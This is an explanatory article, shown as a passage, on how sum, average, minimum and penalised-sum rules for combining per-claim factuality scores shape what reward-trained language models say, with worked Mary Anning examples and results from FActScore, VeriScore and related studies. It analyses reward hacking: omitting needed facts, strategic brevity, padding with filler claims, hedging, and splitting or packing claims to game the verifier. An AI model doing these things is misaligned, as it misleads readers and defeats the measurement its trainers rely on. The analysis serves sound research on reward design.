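# How the rule for combining per-claim scores affects what a trained model omits, pads or hedges

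## What are per-claim scores, and why must they be combined?

Per-claim scoring is a way to grade a long text by splitting it into short factual statements and checking each one separately. Researchers developed it to measure how often language models get facts wrong, and some now also use it to train the models. Training tries to raise a single number for each answer, called the reward. An answer with thirty statements has thirty scores but only one reward, so the designer must choose an aggregation rule to turn the scores into one number. Common rules add the scores, average them, or keep only the lowest, and they often rank the same two answers differently.

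Take the question "Who was Mary Anning?" and this answer:

> Mary Anning was an English fossil collector, born in Lyme Regis in 1799. In 1823 she discovered the first complete plesiosaur skeleton. She became a fellow of the Geological Society of London and died in 1847.

The answer makes about six claims, or checkable statements: Mary Anning's occupation, birthplace, birth year, the plesiosaur, the fellowship and the year of her death. Five are true. The fellowship is false, because the Geological Society of London did not admit women in her lifetime. Each true claim scores 1 and the false one scores 0. We can score two other answers the same way. The short answer is "Mary Anning was an English fossil collector, born in Lyme Regis." The poor answer is "Mary Anning was an English fossil collector and a fellow of the Geological Society of London."

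| Answer | Scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Short | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The long answer scores highest by a wide margin under the sum, but lower than the short answer under both the average and the minimum. Under the minimum it also ties with the poor answer, because one false claim lowers the score by the same amount however many true claims surround it. Deleting the fellowship claim would raise the long answer's average and minimum to 1, but this would only tie it with the short answer, because neither rule gives credit for making five true claims instead of two.

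In symbols, for an answer with $n$ items scored $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

$$\text{sum} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad \text{minimum} = \min(s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

A rank-weighted rule, or ordered weighted average (OWA), sorts the scores from best to worst and adds them up using a fixed weight for each rank. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the last rank gives the minimum. When every score is 0 or 1, the sum is the number of supported claims in the answer (its detail level), and the average is the share of its claims that are supported (its precision).

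### From an answer to a list of scores

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known form of the method. The researchers asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. They paid annotators to break each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and to check every fact against the English Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT averaged 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%.

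Min and colleagues scored individual facts rather than whole sentences because a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts, and about 40% of the sentences contained both kinds. Some earlier evaluations required every piece of information to be correct, which is the minimum rule. In one of the paper's examples, that rule gives zero both to an answer with two thirds of its facts right and to one with a tenth right. Averaging gives the two answers different scores, but it assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that every fact counts equally, whether it is the subject's profession or the name of a school.

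Human checking cost about $4 per biography, far too much for training, where a model produces many thousands of answers. Automatic versions go through four steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims from the answer.
2. A search, in Wikipedia or on the web, retrieves evidence for each claim.
3. A verifier, usually another language model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. A formula combines the verdicts.

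The aggregation rule is applied only at the fourth step, but the claims whose scores it combines depend on the first, where the three standard systems differ. FActScore extracts every claim in the text, one sentence at a time, and leaves pronouns unresolved, which does little harm when the evidence is a single known Wikipedia article. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues built in 2024 for topics beyond biography, reuses FActScore's extraction prompt, then rewrites vague references so that each claim stands alone and discards claims irrelevant to the question. It then searches Google for evidence; *HalluLens* (2025) describes a setup that pairs this search with GPT-3.5-turbo.

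Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both systems treat every sentence as checkable. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the time and place details needed to identify it. It extracts nothing from advice, opinion or fiction. VeriScore finds about two claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 per sentence in its short stories. Three annotators compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore has no relevance check. When Song and colleagues tried SAFE's check on five texts, it removed 11% of the claims, and more than half of those were relevant. For the last step they use F1@K, which corrects the average for answers with too few claims.

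The way an extractor splits text can change the reward even when the answer stays the same. SAFE split a remark that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. That remark can earn four points if the scores are summed, and it carries four times the weight of a remark left as one claim if they are averaged. Repeated claims do not affect the result if the minimum score is used.

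VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* by labelling 300 claims themselves. Where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its typical mistake is to reject a true claim. One such mistake slightly lowers a long answer's average score but reduces its minimum to zero. Two runs of VeriScore over the same answers also returned identical lists of claims less than half the time.

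### From a reward to a changed model

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on a reward. The model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training loop for language models. The policy writes one or more answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each complete answer a reward, and an update makes the answers that did better than expected more probable and the others less so. The loop then repeats with the updated policy. If short answers keep scoring above the rest, this process makes them common, even if the model has no intention of being brief.

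Left alone, this process may find answers that exploit errors in the scorer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns for learned reward models. Most training therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the policy $\pi$ maximises

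$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $r$ the reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point. Lambert derives the exact optimum, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This gives the Anning table a concrete meaning. With $\beta = 1$, training on the sum multiplies the odds of the long answer against the short one by $e^{3}$, about 20. Training on the average moves the odds the other way, by a factor of only 1.2, and training on the minimum moves them the same way by 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor of 1.2 grows to 5.3.

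Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage, $A_i$, is positive. Some versions leave out the division by the standard deviation. Suppose the three Anning answers form one group. Under the sum, the mean is 2.67, so the long answer becomes more likely and the short one less likely. Under the average, the mean is 0.78, with the short answer well above it and the long answer just above. Under the minimum, the mean is 0.33, and the update pushes the long answer down as hard as the poor one.

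GRPO needs rewards during training, and for a long time claim scoring was too slow to provide them. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and verification in parallel.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids the live scoring. Its inventors, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), showed how to train on pairs of answers, one preferred ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$), without a reinforcement learning loop. Let $d(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measure how much likelier an answer has become since training began. The loss for each pair is then

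$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_c) - d(y_r)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the starting model, by more than the rejected one's. Claim scores come in when someone builds the pairs. Chen and colleagues, for instance, sampled ten answers per prompt, ran VeriScore on all of them, and picked the pair with the widest gap in precision, within limits on how far the two could differ in length. In its basic form DPO gives every pair the same weight, so the aggregation rule matters only through the order in which it puts the two answers. For the long and short Anning answers, switching from the sum to the average swaps the preferred answer and the rejected one.

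### Omission, padding, hedging and strategic brevity

Reward hacking means raising the reward without making the improvement the reward was meant to measure. With per-claim scores, it takes a few recurring forms, and a milder version of each appears in ordinary answers before a model is trained on such a reward.

Omission is leaving out something the reader needs because stating it would lower the reward. Min and colleagues reproduce a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but leaves out something the reader needs. It covers her parents, her exclusion from the succession and her humiliation at being declared illegitimate, but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and took the throne.

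Strategic brevity means that the policy makes few claims because a short answer is easier to keep free of error. Chen and colleagues point out that an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and is much easier to produce. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with one claim would be free of error 95% of the time, and an answer with fifty only 8% of the time. Stopping early is even more attractive with real answers, since the biographies in the FActScore study grew less accurate towards the end.

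Padding, by contrast, adds material the reader does not need. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and then giving a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Those facts are filler claims, which are supported but do not address the question.

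The remark about unavailable details is a hedge. To hedge is to qualify, blur or decline a claim instead of stating it plainly. A hedged version of the Anning answer might say that she "had dealings with the learned societies of her day". A search that would refute the fellowship claim would not refute this vaguer one. A model can also hedge by declining to answer at all. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies in the FActScore study, and the FActScore formula leaves such refusals out of the average. A refusal or a "probably" is often honest, and whether a reward can distinguish honest doubt from evasion depends on how it scores the doubtful claim.

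### Who decides how many items there are

All of these habits except hedging work by changing the number of claims, and hedging can change it too, since VeriScore extracts no claims from an opinion. The model's own text determines this number, $n$ in the formulas above. The extractor also affects $n$, as the Longwood House example shows, but it can only split what the model wrote. Similarly, a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning, may score four long steps or twelve short ones for the same problem, depending on how the policy divides its reasoning.

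Rubric criteria, by contrast, are requirements that the grader writes in advance and checks against the whole answer. A rubric for the Anning question might require that the answer name her occupation, mention the plesiosaur and explain that the Geological Society did not admit her. Every answer then has three scores, whatever its length. The long answer meets two of the criteria and the short answer meets one, so the sum and the average are now both higher for the long answer. They always rank answers the same way when $n$ is the same for all answers, because the sum is then $n$ times the average. The minimum is zero for both answers.

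Omissions are also scored differently. The short answer does not mention the plesiosaur, so the list of claims extracted from it has no claim about the plesiosaur and no score to include in the average, but on the rubric the same omission scores zero.

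## When does adding one more claim raise the reward?

Adding a claim raises the expected reward when the probability that the verifier will find support for it exceeds the inclusion threshold, which depends on the aggregation rule. Under a plain sum, the threshold is zero, so any claim with some chance of support raises the expected reward. Under an average, the threshold is the average probability of support for the claims already in the answer. Under a minimum over yes/no scores, no uncertain claim raises the reward.

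The algebra behind these results is short and uses aggregation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies ways to combine several numbers into one.

### Properties of aggregation functions

An aggregation function takes several numbers on a common scale and returns one. Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues (2010), in *Aggregation Functions. Means*, require it to be monotone, so raising one input never lowers the output. For scores between 0 and 1, it must also return 0 for a list of zeros and 1 for a list of ones. The average and the minimum meet both conditions. The sum fails the second, since five ones add up to 5, and counts as an aggregation function only on a scale without an upper limit.

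Most rules for combining claim scores are also symmetric, meaning that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Some are idempotent, which means that if every input equals $x$, the output is also $x$. The average and the minimum are idempotent, but the sum is not, because three scores of 0.5 add up to 1.5.

Grabisch and colleagues recommend symmetry for combining criteria of equal importance or the opinions of anonymous experts, but the claims in an answer are rarely equally important. Unequal weights would be an obvious remedy. Broomell and Wagner (2023), in *The Joint Weighted Average (JWA) Operator*, distinguish weights that belong to a source, such as a trusted expert, from weights that belong to the rank of a value, such as the highest estimate. Source weights can be assigned in advance to a fixed panel of three experts. But the model writes a new list of claims for each answer, so a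 designer who wants to give "occupation" its own weight must first recognise it in the text.

The theory sorts aggregation functions into classes by comparing the output with the lowest and highest inputs.

| Class | Output | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | Never above the lowest input | Minimum, product |
| Averaging | Between the lowest and the highest input | Average, minimum, maximum |
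| Disjunctive | Never below the highest input | Maximum, sum of non-negative scores |
| Mixed | Fits none of the above | Sum with negative scores for unsupported claims |

*Dynamic Ordered Weighted Averaging Functions for Complete Lattices* (Farias, Santiago and Bedregal, 2018) lists the minimum as both conjunctive and averaging, because an output equal to the lowest input satisfies both definitions.

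The classes differ in whether a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another, which is called compensation. *Monograph*, Grabisch and colleagues' summary of their handbook, compares conjunctive functions to a logical "and": the result is high only if every input is high, so a high value cannot compensate for a low one. Averaging functions generally do compensate, though the minimum is an exception. Five true claims about Anning therefore keep the average high despite one false claim, but the minimum stays at zero.

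A reward needs a conjunctive rule if it should measure whether an answer is free of any error, and an average if it should measure how accurate the claims are on the whole. *Matrix Aggregation Operators* (Gutiérrez, Urio-Larrea and colleagues, 2026) associates conjunctive functions with combining different properties of one object, such as whether a person is both tall and rich. Averages also make sense for one property across a group, such as how tall John, Mary and Peter are as a group. An answer fits either description, because it can be treated as one object or as a group of claims.

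### Lists of varying length

The usual definition fixes the number of inputs in advance, and Gutiérrez and colleagues still define aggregation operators that way. An answer may contain two claims or forty, so a reward needs an extended function, which accepts a list of any length. Gągolewski (2015), in *Data Fusion. Theory, Methods, and Applications*, treats it as a family of ordinary functions, one for each length:

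$$F = \left(F^{(2)}, F^{(3)}, F^{(4)}, \dots\right)$$

The definition does not connect the members of this family. Gągolewski calls a property arity-free if it constrains each length separately ("arity" is the number of inputs) and arity-dependent if it links one length to another. Monotonicity, symmetry and idempotence are all arity-free, so they constrain how the reward responds when a score changes but not how it responds when a score is added to the list.

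A rule can pass every standard test and still raise the reward when a false claim is added. Grabisch and colleagues give an artificial example, which nobody would train on, that returns the minimum score if the number of scores is odd and the maximum if it is even. This rule is monotone, symmetric, idempotent and averaging. It gives an answer with scores 1, 0 and 1 a reward of 0. Adding a second false claim raises the reward to 1, and adding a third brings it back to 0. The ordinary average also responds differently to raising a score and adding one, though less dramatically. Raising any score raises the average, but adding a score of 0.5 to the list (1, 1) lowers it from 1 to 0.83.

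Associativity is one property that does link lengths. An associative rule can process a list one item at a time, combining the result so far with the next score:

$$F(s_1, \dots, s_n, s_{n+1}) = F\big(F(s_1, \dots, s_n),\, s_{n+1}\big)$$

The sum, the product and the minimum are associative. If an associative rule is also conjunctive, the right-hand side can be no larger than either of its two inputs, and one of those inputs is the old reward:

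$$F\big(F(s_1, \dots, s_n),\, s_{n+1}\big) \le \min\big(F(s_1, \dots, s_n),\, s_{n+1}\big) \le F(s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

So adding a claim never raises the reward. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that, under an associative disjunctive rule, adding a claim never lowers it. Neither result applies to the average, because it is not associative. Averaging 0 with 0 and then averaging the result with 1 gives 0.5, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 1 gives 0.25.

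The closest problem with an established literature is how to rate scientists. Each scientist has any number of papers, and each paper has a quality score, such as its citation count. *Scientific impact assessment cannot be fair* (Gagolewski, 2013) describes the aim as a single number that reflects both the quality of the papers and the author's productivity, much as a reward for factual answers should reflect both precision and detail. The literature usually requires this number to be arity-monotonic, which means that adding a paper never lowers it. All nine indices tabulated in Gągolewski's 2015 book meet this requirement, including the h-index, the largest number $h$ such that $h$ papers have at least $h$ citations each.

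The requirement is sensible for papers, since an uncited paper takes nothing away from the cited ones. It is less sensible for claims, because a false claim can mislead the reader. A reward for accuracy should therefore sometimes fall when a claim is added. The plain sum is arity-monotonic, so it never falls. The average can rise or fall, and the minimum can only fall or stay the same.

### Thresholds for four rules

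Suppose a model can make six claims about Mary Anning, with these made-up probabilities of support: her occupation (0.95), birthplace (0.9), year of birth (0.8), year of death (0.6), discovery of the plesiosaur (0.4) and fellowship of the Geological Society (0.2). A probability of 0.6 means that the verifier supports six in ten of the claims the model makes with this confidence. For now, we assume that the claims are independent. The table gives the expected reward as the model adds claims, with the highest value in each column in bold.

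| Claims in the answer | Sum | Sum with penalty ($L = 1$) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.95 | 0.90 | **0.950** | **0.950** |
| + birthplace | 1.85 | 1.70 | 0.925 | 0.855 |
| + year of birth | 2.65 | 2.30 | 0.883 | 0.684 |
| + year of death | 3.25 | **2.50** | 0.813 | 0.410 |
| + plesiosaur | 3.65 | 2.30 | 0.730 | 0.164 |
| + fellowship | **3.85** | 1.70 | 0.642 | 0.033 |

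The rows add claims from the most to the least likely. No other choice of claims does better at a given length because, by monotonicity and symmetry, swapping a claim for a more likely one never lowers the expected reward. That leaves only the length to choose, and the best length is six claims under the first rule, four under the second, and one under the third and fourth.

**Sum.** Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported raises the expected sum by $p$, so any claim with a positive chance is worth adding. An unsupported claim scores 0, which is the sum's extended neutral element, a score that can join the list without changing the result. The best answer therefore includes the fellowship, which is probably false, and the answer's expected precision is only 64%.

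Giving each further item less weight does not remove the incentive to guess. Gągolewski describes a rule for rating scientists that ranks their papers from most to least cited and gives them weights of 1, 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 and so on. An author with citation counts of 60, 30, 10 and 4 scores 76.7, while an author with the same total of 104 spread over seventeen papers scores 36.9. With yes/no claims, an answer with $k$ supported claims would earn $\sqrt{k}$ under this rule. The tenth supported claim adds much less than the first, but an unsupported claim still does not lower the reward, so the threshold stays at zero.

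**Sum with a penalty.** Now let a supported claim score $+1$ and an unsupported claim score $-L$. Adding a claim changes the expected reward by

$$p - L(1 - p)$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

With $L = 1$ the threshold is 0.5, and the best answer leaves out the plesiosaur and the fellowship. With $L = 3$ the threshold is 0.75, and the best answer also leaves out the year of death. The threshold does not depend on what else the answer contains, so the model can decide on each claim separately.

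Subtracting a fixed amount $c$ from the reward for every claim, supported or not, is the same rule on a different scale. A supported claim then adds $1 - c$ and an unsupported one subtracts $c$, which is equivalent to a penalty of $L = c/(1-c)$. A designer who subtracts half a point per claim to keep answers short therefore also sets a confidence threshold of 50%.

**Average.** If the $n$ claims in an answer have an average score of $m$, adding one with score $s$ changes the average to

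$$\frac{nm + s}{n + 1} = m + \frac{s - m}{n + 1}$$

Adding a claim raises the average score only if the new claim's score exceeds the current average. The same is true of expected scores, so the new claim's probability must exceed the average probability of the claims already in the answer. This holds even if the claims are not independent, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If an answer contains only its likeliest claim, adding any less likely claim lowers the expected average. Even birthplace, at 0.9, lowers it from 0.95 to 0.925.

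Averaging favours a short answer when the model can drop its doubtful claims, but favours padding when it has to keep them, because any claim that scores above the current average raises it. Suppose the question is about the plesiosaur, so the model has to include that claim, at 0.4. Its claims about occupation, birthplace and year of birth would then each raise the average, to 0.76 with all three. Adding nine near-certain filler claims at 0.99 instead would raise it to 0.93.

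A single error also lowers the average less in a longer answer. An answer with three supported claims out of four averages 0.75, while an answer with a single supported claim averages 1. Adding the same false claim to both reverses their order, because the longer answer falls to 0.6 and the shorter one to 0.5. Gągolewski lists the absence of such reversals as a separate property, called independence. The plain sum has this property because adding the same claim changes every answer's total by the same amount.

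**Minimum.** Over yes/no scores, the minimum is 1 if the verifier supports every claim and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore the probability that every claim is supported, which for independent claims is the product of their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(s_1, \dots, s_n)\right] = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Each new claim multiplies this product by a number no greater than 1, so a claim that is certain leaves the reward unchanged and any other claim lowers it.

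Real claims are seldom independent. A model that has confused Mary Anning with someone else will probably get several facts wrong together. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which Gągolewski's book also covers, limit how much difference this can make. For claims with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the chance that both are supported lies between $\max(0,\, p + q - 1)$ and $\min(p, q)$. For occupation and birthplace this range runs from 0.85 to 0.9, so adding the birthplace lowers the expected reward by between 0.05 and 0.10. Adding a claim leaves the expected reward unchanged only if the claim is sure to be supported whenever the others are. For example, "born in England" can be added after "born in Lyme Regis" without lowering the reward, at least with a consistent verifier.

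Adding a claim lowers the expected minimum by less when that minimum is already low. A claim at 0.9 lowers it by 0.095 if the answer contains only the occupation, but by 0.016 if the answer already contains the first five claims. Adding doubtful claims to an answer that will almost certainly fail therefore reduces the expected minimum very little.

These results assume yes/no verdicts. If the verifier returns a graded score instead, the minimum falls only when a new claim scores below the current lowest. For example, adding a claim that scores 0.8 to an answer that already contains one at 0.6 does not change the minimum.

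None of the four thresholds depends on whether the reader needs the claim. The filler claim that Lyme Regis is a town in England, with a probability of 0.99, adds 0.99 to the sum and 0.98 to the penalised sum, and it raises any average below 0.99. Only the minimum gives no reason to include it, because adding a claim can't raise the minimum, and the same is true of the claim about the plesiosaur.

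### What is an answer without claims worth?

The table starts at one claim because two of the rules have no obvious value for an empty list. The average would be zero divided by zero, and there is no lowest score to take. The theory mostly leaves this case out. Gągolewski's extended functions are defined for two or more inputs, and those of Grabisch and colleagues for one or more. In training, however, the model may well produce an answer without claims, so the designer has to pick a score for it, and that score can determine which answer earns the highest reward.

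For an associative rule, a natural choice of score for an empty answer is the neutral element, because joining an empty list of claims to another list should not change the other list's score. The neutral element is 0 for the sum and 1 for the minimum over yes/no scores. Python follows the same convention, and its function for checking whether every item in a list is true returns "true" for an empty list. A reward that only tests whether every claim is supported would therefore give a blank answer a perfect score, above the 0.95 that the model can expect from its safest claim.

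Call the value of an empty answer $v$. Under the average and the minimum, the best answer with any claims at all is worth the probability of the likeliest claim, so the model does better to make no claims if $v$ is higher than that. In effect, $v$ is the inclusion threshold for the first claim:

- With $v = 0$, making one claim always beats making none, even if the model's best guess has a 5% chance of support.
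- With $v = 0.5$, the model should make one claim when its best guess is more likely than not to be supported, and none otherwise.
- With $v = 1$, no uncertain claim is worth making.

The penalised sum is less sensitive to the value $v$ given to an empty answer. With $v = 0$, the best answer is empty exactly when no claim has a probability of being correct above $L/(1+L)$. In the Anning example with $L = 1$, an empty answer would need a value above 2.5 to beat the best list.

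With VeriScore, a page of advice or opinion gets the same reward, $v$, as a refusal. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, which is workable for comparing finished models. During training, though, leaving them out means that the update doesn't push the model to refuse more or less often.

### Splitting, merging and repeating claims

The number of claims can change while the information stays the same. "Anning was born in Lyme Regis in 1799" might count as one claim or two. If the two parts are independent and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 of being correct, the combined claim has a probability of 0.72. The table shows the expected reward for an answer containing only this sentence.

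| Version | Sum | Sum with penalty ($L = 1$) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined claim | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Two separate claims | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Two claims, birthplace stated twice | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Splitting a claim in two helps under the sum because each part can earn its own point. It helps under the average because an error in one part no longer makes the other count as wrong. Splitting doesn't change the minimum, since the answer passes only if both parts are right, whether the extractor treats them as one claim or two.

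With a penalty, the effect can go the other way. For parts with probabilities $p$ and $q$, splitting changes the expected reward by

$$(1 + L)(p + q - pq) - L$$

$p + q - pq$ is the chance that at least one part is supported, so splitting helps when that chance exceeds $L/(1+L)$, the same threshold as before. The plesiosaur and fellowship claims have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, which gives a 52% chance that at least one is supported. With $L = 1$, stating them separately has an expected reward of −0.80, slightly better than −0.84 for combining them. With $L = 3$, combining them has an expected reward of −2.68, much better than −3.60 for stating them separately, because two probable errors incur one penalty instead of two.

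The average rewards the same kind of packing. An answer with three supported and two unsupported claims has a precision of 0.6. If the two errors share one claim, precision rises to 0.75, although the reader sees the same errors. A model gets the highest average by spreading safe material over many claims and packing doubtful material into few. How far it can exploit this depends on whether the extractor divides long sentences into separate claims. A process reward model offers less protection if it uses the policy's own division into steps.

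Repetition is easiest to exploit under the sum, where stating everything twice doubles the reward. Grabisch and colleagues call the average strongly idempotent because repeating the whole list leaves it unchanged, but repeating only part of the list can change it. If the model makes all six Anning claims and states her occupation six more times, the expected average rises from 0.64 to 0.80. In *Set-based extended aggregation functions*, Mesiar, Kolesárová and colleagues (2019) study rules that ignore both the order and the repetition of inputs, and note that this requirement severely constrains an extended function. The minimum and the maximum satisfy it, but the average and the sum need a separate step to remove duplicates. That step must also catch paraphrases and overlaps, such as the four claims that SAFE extracted about Longwood House.

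Even under the minimum rule, repeating a claim leaves the reward unchanged only if the verifier is consistent. Suppose that it wrongly rejects a true claim 5% of the time, independently at each check. Four versions of the same true claim would then all pass only 81% of the time, so an extractor that produces overlapping claims would lower the reward of a correct answer.

Some systems also combine scores in two stages, first within each sentence and then across sentences. An associative rule gives the same result as combining all the claims at once, but the average does not. Suppose one sentence has a single supported claim and another has one supported claim out of four. Two of the five claims are supported, so the average over claims is 0.4, but the average of the two sentence averages is 0.625. Two-stage averaging preserves the average over claims only if each sentence's average counts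 once for every claim in it, a property called decomposability. Without that weighting, a model can raise its reward by putting safe claims in short sentences of their own and grouping its doubtful ones together.

### From thresholds to trained models

An inclusion threshold identifies the best answer under the objective. It does not predict how far training will move a model towards that answer.

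The model can exploit a threshold only if it can tell likely claims from unlikely ones. If it chose among the six Anning claims at random, its expected average would be 0.64 whether it made one claim or all six, so it would have no incentive to be brief. With $L = 1$, each random claim would still add 0.28 on average, so the best policy would be to make all six, for an expected total of 1.7, compared with 2.5 for a model that could tell the claims apart. Under the minimum, making fewer claims would still raise the expected reward. Under the average, even a signal as crude as a claim's position in the text may be enough to restore the incentive to be brief, because accuracy declines over the course of the FActScore biographies.

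The relevant probability is also that of a favourable verdict, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true. Even if a model can reliably recall an obscure fact, the claim is unlikely to be judged supported when the search is likely to be inconclusive. The average, the minimum and the penalised sum can all then give a higher expected reward for leaving it out.

How far the policy moves also depends on the KL penalty. Under the average, the one-claim answer has an expected reward 0.31 higher than the six-claim answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the short answer against the long one at the exact optimum are about 22 times what they were in the starting model. If the starting model wrote the long answer a hundred times as often as the short one, the fully trained policy would still write it more than four times as often. With $\beta = 0.01$, it would almost always write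 the short answer instead of the long one. Training can also reinforce only the answers that the model samples, so if the model never stops after one claim, GRPO has no one-claim answer to compare with the rest.

Other terms in the reward can change the thresholds. Filler that SAFE's relevance check catches doesn't change the reward under any of the four rules. A separate penalty for irrelevant claims would make the same filler lower the reward. Neither the check nor the penalty gives the model an incentive to mention the plesiosaur.

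## What do rewards based on the average do to answers?

Given the inclusion threshold for an average, training should make a policy leave out doubtful claims and add easy true ones. The second effect, dilution, lowers the error rate without removing any errors. If an answer has two errors in ten claims, adding ten safe claims lowers its error rate from 20% to 10%. Each further halving takes twice as many additions as the one before, so reaching 5% takes twenty more claims and reaching 2.5% takes another forty.

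Omission lowers the error rate faster, but it usually removes some true claims too. Suppose a model assigns six of its ten claims a 100% chance of being true and the other four a 50% chance. By these estimates, dropping the four doubtful claims removes, on average, two errors and two true claims.

Precision rises in both cases, and also when the model gets more facts right. Separate counts of supported and unsupported claims help distinguish the three cases.

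| What the policy does | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits doubtful claims | Fall | Fall | Unchanged |
| Dilutes its errors | Rise | Unchanged | Falls |
| Replaces errors with correct facts | Rise | Fall | Unchanged |

### Training on ranked pairs

The first precision rewards were used to rank pairs of answers for DPO. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each prompt from small Llama models and scored each answer by the share of its claims that FActScore counted as supported. Their method, FactTune, preferred the higher-scoring answer in every pair with unequal scores.

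The effect of the average-based reward on detail depended on the starting model. Tian and colleagues first fine-tuned one Llama-2 model on sample answers. Training with the reward then raised its correct facts per biography from 13.5 to 19.3 and cut its incorrect facts from 6.5 to 2.8. Llama-2-Chat already wrote more detailed biographies, and both of its counts fell, from 21.4 to 20.0 correct facts and from 6.3 to 4.4 incorrect ones. Off-topic filler does not explain the first model's gains, because the researchers found that essentially every fact in the biographies concerned the right person. On medical questions, where they counted only relevant facts, correct facts also rose, from 10.7 to 13.3.

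A second version of FactTune shows omission more clearly. It scores each claim using only the model's own confidence in it, then averages the scores. A model can raise that average by leaving out claims it is less sure of. In Llama-1's biographies, incorrect facts fell from 6.5 to 2.4, but correct facts also fell, from 13.5 to 9.7. In the medical answers, however, correct facts increased slightly.

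*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to general instructions with the much larger Llama-2 70B. The full method combines preference pairs for following instructions with pairs for factual precision, but one model was trained on the precision pairs alone, which isolates the effect of the average. Its biographies had fewer errors than before (23.9 instead of 26.8) and slightly fewer correct facts (19.8 instead of 21.1). On two other sets of factual questions, errors fell by more than a third, while correct facts rose by 5% on one set and fell by 6% on the other. This is mild omission at most, partly because *FLAME* discarded any pair whose two answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

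Omission seems to be more consistent when the policy trains on live scores. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with baselines that use FActScore rewards on Qwen2.5 models. It reports that these baselines, including one that used GRPO, consistently sacrificed recall for precision. Recall measures how many of the expected facts an answer contains.

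### Precision as a live reward

Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested a precision reward both alone and with terms meant to stop the policy from exploiting it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering. An answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$ earned

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

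The first term is smoothed precision, the average with 1 added to the denominator. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The third adds $\mu$ if the original Llama, acting as judge, prefers the answer to one of its own. Its instructions tell it not to worry about factual accuracy or be swayed by length. An answer without the required markers around its reasoning and its final text gets a reward of −1.

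Before using this reward, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers to about 3,000 synthetic questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the one with the highest plain precision. Averaged over six benchmarks, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, and supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

That looks like omission, though the prompt used to sample the answers may have contributed. It included two worked examples in which the model leaves out details it cannot confirm, such as the time Chicago's Haymarket rally began in 1886. However, it also ended with a request for as many specific details as possible.

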